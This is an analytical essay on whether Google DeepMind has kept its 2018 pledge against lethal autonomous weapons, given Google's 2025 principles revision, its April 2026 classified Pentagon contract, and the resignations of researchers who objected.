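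If a defence ministry had asked Google in 2018 for software to help aim artillery, an engineer could have objected that Google's ban on weapons forbade the work. Since 2025, she would have to show that Google had weighed the benefits and risks wrongly, probably without seeing how it had weighed them. The people who weighed them would also know how much the contract was worth. A rule made in advance is useful mainly because it protects against this kind of pressure, and Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he wanted Google's ethics commitments "to hold under pressure".

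The best argument for weighing each case is that a fixed rule can give bad answers. The 2018 ban would have stopped Google from helping Ukraine aim artillery at an invading army, and many people who dislike the arms trade would have wanted Google to help. Hassabis's doubts about setting strict limits years in advance apply here. But this is a reason to revise the ban, not to remove it as Google did. Google could have allowed some work on weapons and still ruled out lethal autonomous weapons, which Hassabis said that same month he opposed, but the revised Principles don't exclude them.

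In May 2026, DeepMind employees seeking union recognition asked Google to reinstate the commitment it had published after the Maven protests, Fortune reported.

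## What did the 2018 pledge commit DeepMind to, and has it been kept?

On 18 July 2018, six weeks after Google published its AI Principles, Max Tegmark of FLI announced a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons at an AI conference in Stockholm. DeepMind signed as a company, and Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman also signed individually. The pledge was a promise about their own work, unlike the earlier open letters, in which they had asked governments to act.

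There is no public evidence that DeepMind has helped anyone build a lethal autonomous weapon. But in April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models, which DeepMind builds, for classified work. The reported terms make it very hard for anyone, including DeepMind, to tell whether DeepMind is keeping the pledge.

### Who signed

More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by the launch, according to FLI's press release (Conn, 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*). By early August the totals had passed 220 and 2,800 (Kumar, 2018, *FLI July, 2018 Newsletter*). FLI's page has since shown 5,218 signatures. The page is dated 6 June 2018, so FLI probably began collecting names weeks before the launch, but after Google told its staff that it would leave Project Maven.

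The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* lists "Google DeepMind" first among the organisations that signed, but it lists neither Google nor its parent, Alphabet. Some senior Google employees signed as individuals, including Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, and Jay Yagnik, a vice-president. At least a dozen DeepMind researchers did too.

The 2023 merger with Google Brain raises doubt about whether this promise still applies, as it does for the 2014 bar, but it would be odd if a company could escape a promise by absorbing another team. The personal signatures still apply to the people who gave them. Anca Dragan signed as a Berkeley professor and Zoubin Ghahramani as chief scientist of Uber, and both later took senior jobs at Google DeepMind.

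### What the signatories promised

Signatories of the pledge promised to "neither participate in nor support" lethal autonomous weapons at any stage, from development and manufacture to sale and use. The promise not to participate is fairly clear, and means DeepMind could not write the targeting software for such a weapon or sell one.

"Support" is much vaguer. It presumably covers funding a company that makes these weapons, and on the broadest reading it would also cover selling electricity to the factory, which nobody can have intended. On a sensible reading, whether help counts as support would depend on how much it contributes to the weapon and whether the helper knows, or ought to know, what the help is for. But the pledge contains no such test, and a general-purpose AI model falls somewhere between targeting software and electricity.

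Another signatory, the AI company Lucid, made a clearer promise. *About the LAWS Pledge* (Conn, 2018) reproduces a statement from FLI's website in which the company said it would "not allow use of any AI technology it creates for weaponry". That promise covers customers' use of the technology and applies to all weapons, whereas DeepMind promised only to limit its own conduct on autonomous weapons.

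In its press release, FLI says that the term "lethal autonomous weapons" excludes the drones in use at the time, which were under human control, and systems that only defend against other weapons. Neither exclusion appears in the pledge itself. Both documents also leave some cases unsettled, such as the drones Israel has sold that can attack radar installations autonomously. The target is a machine, but the attack may well kill the people operating it.

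The pledge was far narrower than the 2014 bar on military use. Defense One's *Google DeepMind Researchers Join Pledge Not to Work in Lethal AI* pointed out that DeepMind could still work for the armed forces, and could even use its neural networks to classify images, as Google had done for Maven.

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) also names no body to monitor the signatories, sets no penalty for breaking it, and gives no end date or way to withdraw. The signatories gave the lack of international laws as their reason for acting, so one could argue that the promise would lapse if governments passed such laws, but governments have not done so.

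The 2018 pledge was the first time that the people behind appeals against lethal autonomous weapons had "pledged individually to not develop such technology", according to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), a copy of The Verge's report on a US military website. Tegmark said AI leaders were "shifting from talk to action". But the pledge required almost no change from DeepMind in 2018, because the company did not make weapons and its technology was reportedly already off limits to the military.

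### The objections of 2018

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that AI researchers needed to do more than opt out. They also needed to explain their concerns to policymakers and soldiers and help them understand the limitations of AI systems, according to an introduction to his MIT Technology Review interview that CNAS (2018) posted. In a CNN article that CNAS lists under his name, Scharre (2018) predicted that work on autonomous weapons would continue regardless and said the signatories' refusal might be "largely symbolic".

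Scharre was right that the signatories could not stop the weapons by themselves. None of the big arms manufacturers is on FLI's list. But researchers can refuse to build a weapon and still tell military leaders why it is likely to fail. Scharre's advice conflicts with the pledge only if the military stops listening to people who won't work on its weapons. That may happen to some extent, since engineers on a project usually learn more about it and have more influence over it than outside critics.

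The organisers knew that these weapons were hard to define. In the month of the launch, FLI released a podcast in which Scharre, Toby Walsh and others discussed this difficulty, among other topics. FLI's working test, given in the press release, was whether a person makes the final decision to authorise lethal force. Like the 2015 letter, this test does not specify how much thought the person must give to the decision.

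In its questions and answers, FLI also listed the familiar objections that countries without the weapons would be at a disadvantage and that robots could be destroyed instead of soldiers being killed. One signatory replied on the same page that the "rogue" actors who eventually get such weapons may include the weapons' original sponsors. Walsh's answer, that machines "do not have the ethics" to decide who lives and who dies, would not persuade a government that expects its enemies to use autonomous weapons.

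The Verge, in a report copied on the website MacSurfer, defended the pledge more modestly, saying that even a commitment this narrow is "better than no promise at all". The report also gave an example of outsiders enforcing a standard without a formal penalty. After researchers threatened to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, its president promised not to develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". Such a threat works only if outsiders can find out what the institution is doing.

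### Google's contract with the Pentagon

Google signed its agreement for classified work on 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Pentagon official confirmed the deal, and Google said it had amended an existing contract. Neither the Pentagon nor Google has published the full text. The best account of the terms comes from The Information, which cited one person familiar with the matter. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) summarises that account.

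Google's "any lawful use" contract lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Google must help adjust the AI's safety settings and filters when the government asks, and has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, including target selection, or for domestic mass surveillance, unless humans have appropriate oversight and control.

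The limit to lawful purposes does little to exclude autonomous weapons, because no treaty bans them. American policy does not ban them either. A 2012 Pentagon directive, since updated, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a human to decide on each attack.

The sentence about autonomous weapons is also weak. In a contract, "should not" normally expresses a wish, while "shall not" imposes a duty, and experts told Nolan that the wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Even a binding version would have been less strict than the pledge. Suppose an officer launches 50 armed drones, watches them on a screen and can call them back, but does not choose whom they attack. The Pentagon could call that appropriate oversight, but the drones would still be autonomous weapons under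 the pledge's definition, because they select and engage targets without human intervention.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Nolan that Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. OpenAI's Pentagon contract seemed to lack such a clause and to give a firmer guarantee on some domestic surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of the contract. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, thought that on the available evidence Google's terms were "strictly weaker".

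Google told Reuters it remained committed to the consensus that AI should not be used for autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". It said that providing access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible way to support national security. The Pentagon has said it has no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, it is unclear why the Pentagon would not accept a binding ban, although a military customer may not want a supplier to judge its operations.

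Google also had reason to fear refusing. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic, a rival AI company, a supply-chain risk after it would not drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But Google is far larger and has many other customers, so it could presumably have survived losing the Pentagon's business.

### Does the contract break the pledge?

In July 2026 Turner, the researcher who left DeepMind over the contract, wrote that the contract and the 2025 revision of Google's Principles "appear to violate" the pledge. He argued that Google has signed away its ability to restrict how the Pentagon uses its models, and that the Pentagon wants autonomous weapons. He concluded that someone who promised not to support such weapons, but stays to build those models, is supporting them.

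Turner thinks an honest signatory can explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, admit to no longer standing by it, or quit. He objects most to people who keep the credit for signing and say nothing. He argues that if they do not act when their own red line is at stake, others will have little reason to believe their next commitment.

One reply is that failing to forbid a use is different from supporting it, which is convincing for most of what an army might do with a chatbot. An officer who uses Gemini, Google's main AI model, to schedule lorries is not building an autonomous weapon, even if the same contract would allow another officer to try to build one. A DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too slow and too large to run on something like a drone. The more immediate possibility is that military engineers use Gemini to write or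 test a weapon's software, in which case Google's model would have helped with "development", in the pledge's terms.

The reply is weaker for the clause on safety filters, because that clause requires Google to act. If Google agreed to a Pentagon request to switch off a filter so that Gemini would help with an autonomous weapon, that would be hard to describe as merely failing to forbid a use. Nobody has reported such a request. In his longer essay on leaving the company, Turner also answers that a blindfold does not absolve anyone of responsibility. This seems right where a company chose the blindfold, but it shows that DeepMind was reckless about its promise, not that DeepMind broke it.

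DeepMind could also argue that Google, which never signed the pledge, signed the contract. This may defend DeepMind against the charge of participating, but it is a poor defence against the charge of support, because DeepMind makes the product.

Another reply is that signatories do more good by staying. Hassabis has long preferred having a say in decisions to relying on formal rules. Turner asks what this has achieved, since the contract contains no binding concession on ethics. He had sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with alternative contract terms, and Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner their assessment. Hassabis or others may have argued against worse terms in private, but Turner thought the final terms were close to the worst he could imagine.

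The best evidence for influence from inside is Google's withdrawal from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology to control swarms of autonomous drones by voice. According to The Next Web, a commander would say a word such as "left", and the software would turn it into digital instructions. Google entered the contest in early 2026 and its entry was among the successful ones, but the company withdrew on 11 February. According to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026), internal records show that the decision followed an ethics review.

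Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", and a spokesperson said it wanted to focus on work "where our models are most effective", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. Companies often give bland reasons for awkward decisions, so the records are probably the better guide. If so, Google's reviewers may have been stricter than the pledge required, since it is unclear whether the drones would have attacked anyone without a person's approval. Elon Musk had signed the pledge too, and his company xAI also advanced in the contest.

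The reviewers could assess the drone project because the Pentagon had described it. But under the April contract, the Pentagon does not need to tell Google what it is doing with Gemini, so there may be projects that an ethics review can't stop because the reviewers never hear about them.

Neither Hassabis nor Google appears to have explained in public how the pledge applies to the contract. Hassabis defended Google's Principles to Axios in 2025, but that was more than a year before the deal. He could easily give an explanation. He could say, for example, that he reads "support" as knowingly helping with a particular weapon, and say what he would do if he learned that the Pentagon had used Gemini for one.

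### The people who left

Nolan reports that about 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and that the number of signatories later reached around a thousand. Google's managers told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the US military. A few people then resigned.

Turner left on 9 June. Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on Android security, announced his resignation the same month. Mayrhofer described himself as a pacifist who had long ago decided not to contribute to offensive military work, according to People Matters.

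Two more DeepMind researchers resigned in October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that Sofia Liguori, who had worked on routing power through electrical grids, objected to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. Andreas Kirsch was more concerned with oversight. According to a Chinese summary by 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, he told the BBC that Google seemed unable to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and seemed to know little about them. Google replied that it reviews all such contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI Principles.

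Jeff Dean was the most prominent signatory to leave. He had spoken out against using AI for lethal autonomous weapons and signed a court brief in support of Anthropic. Turner had hoped he would threaten to resign over the deal. Dean stayed when Google signed, then left in August 2026. Nothing public links his departure to the contract.

Suleyman had already left DeepMind in 2019. In *The Coming Wave*, his 2023 book with Michael Bhaskar, he described the killing of an Iranian nuclear scientist with a remotely operated machine gun, and warned that AI would make such weapons cheaper and more widely available. Microsoft hired him in 2024 to run its consumer AI business. Microsoft has since agreed to Pentagon terms similar to Google's, so Turner's challenge to the signatories at Google also applies to Suleyman.
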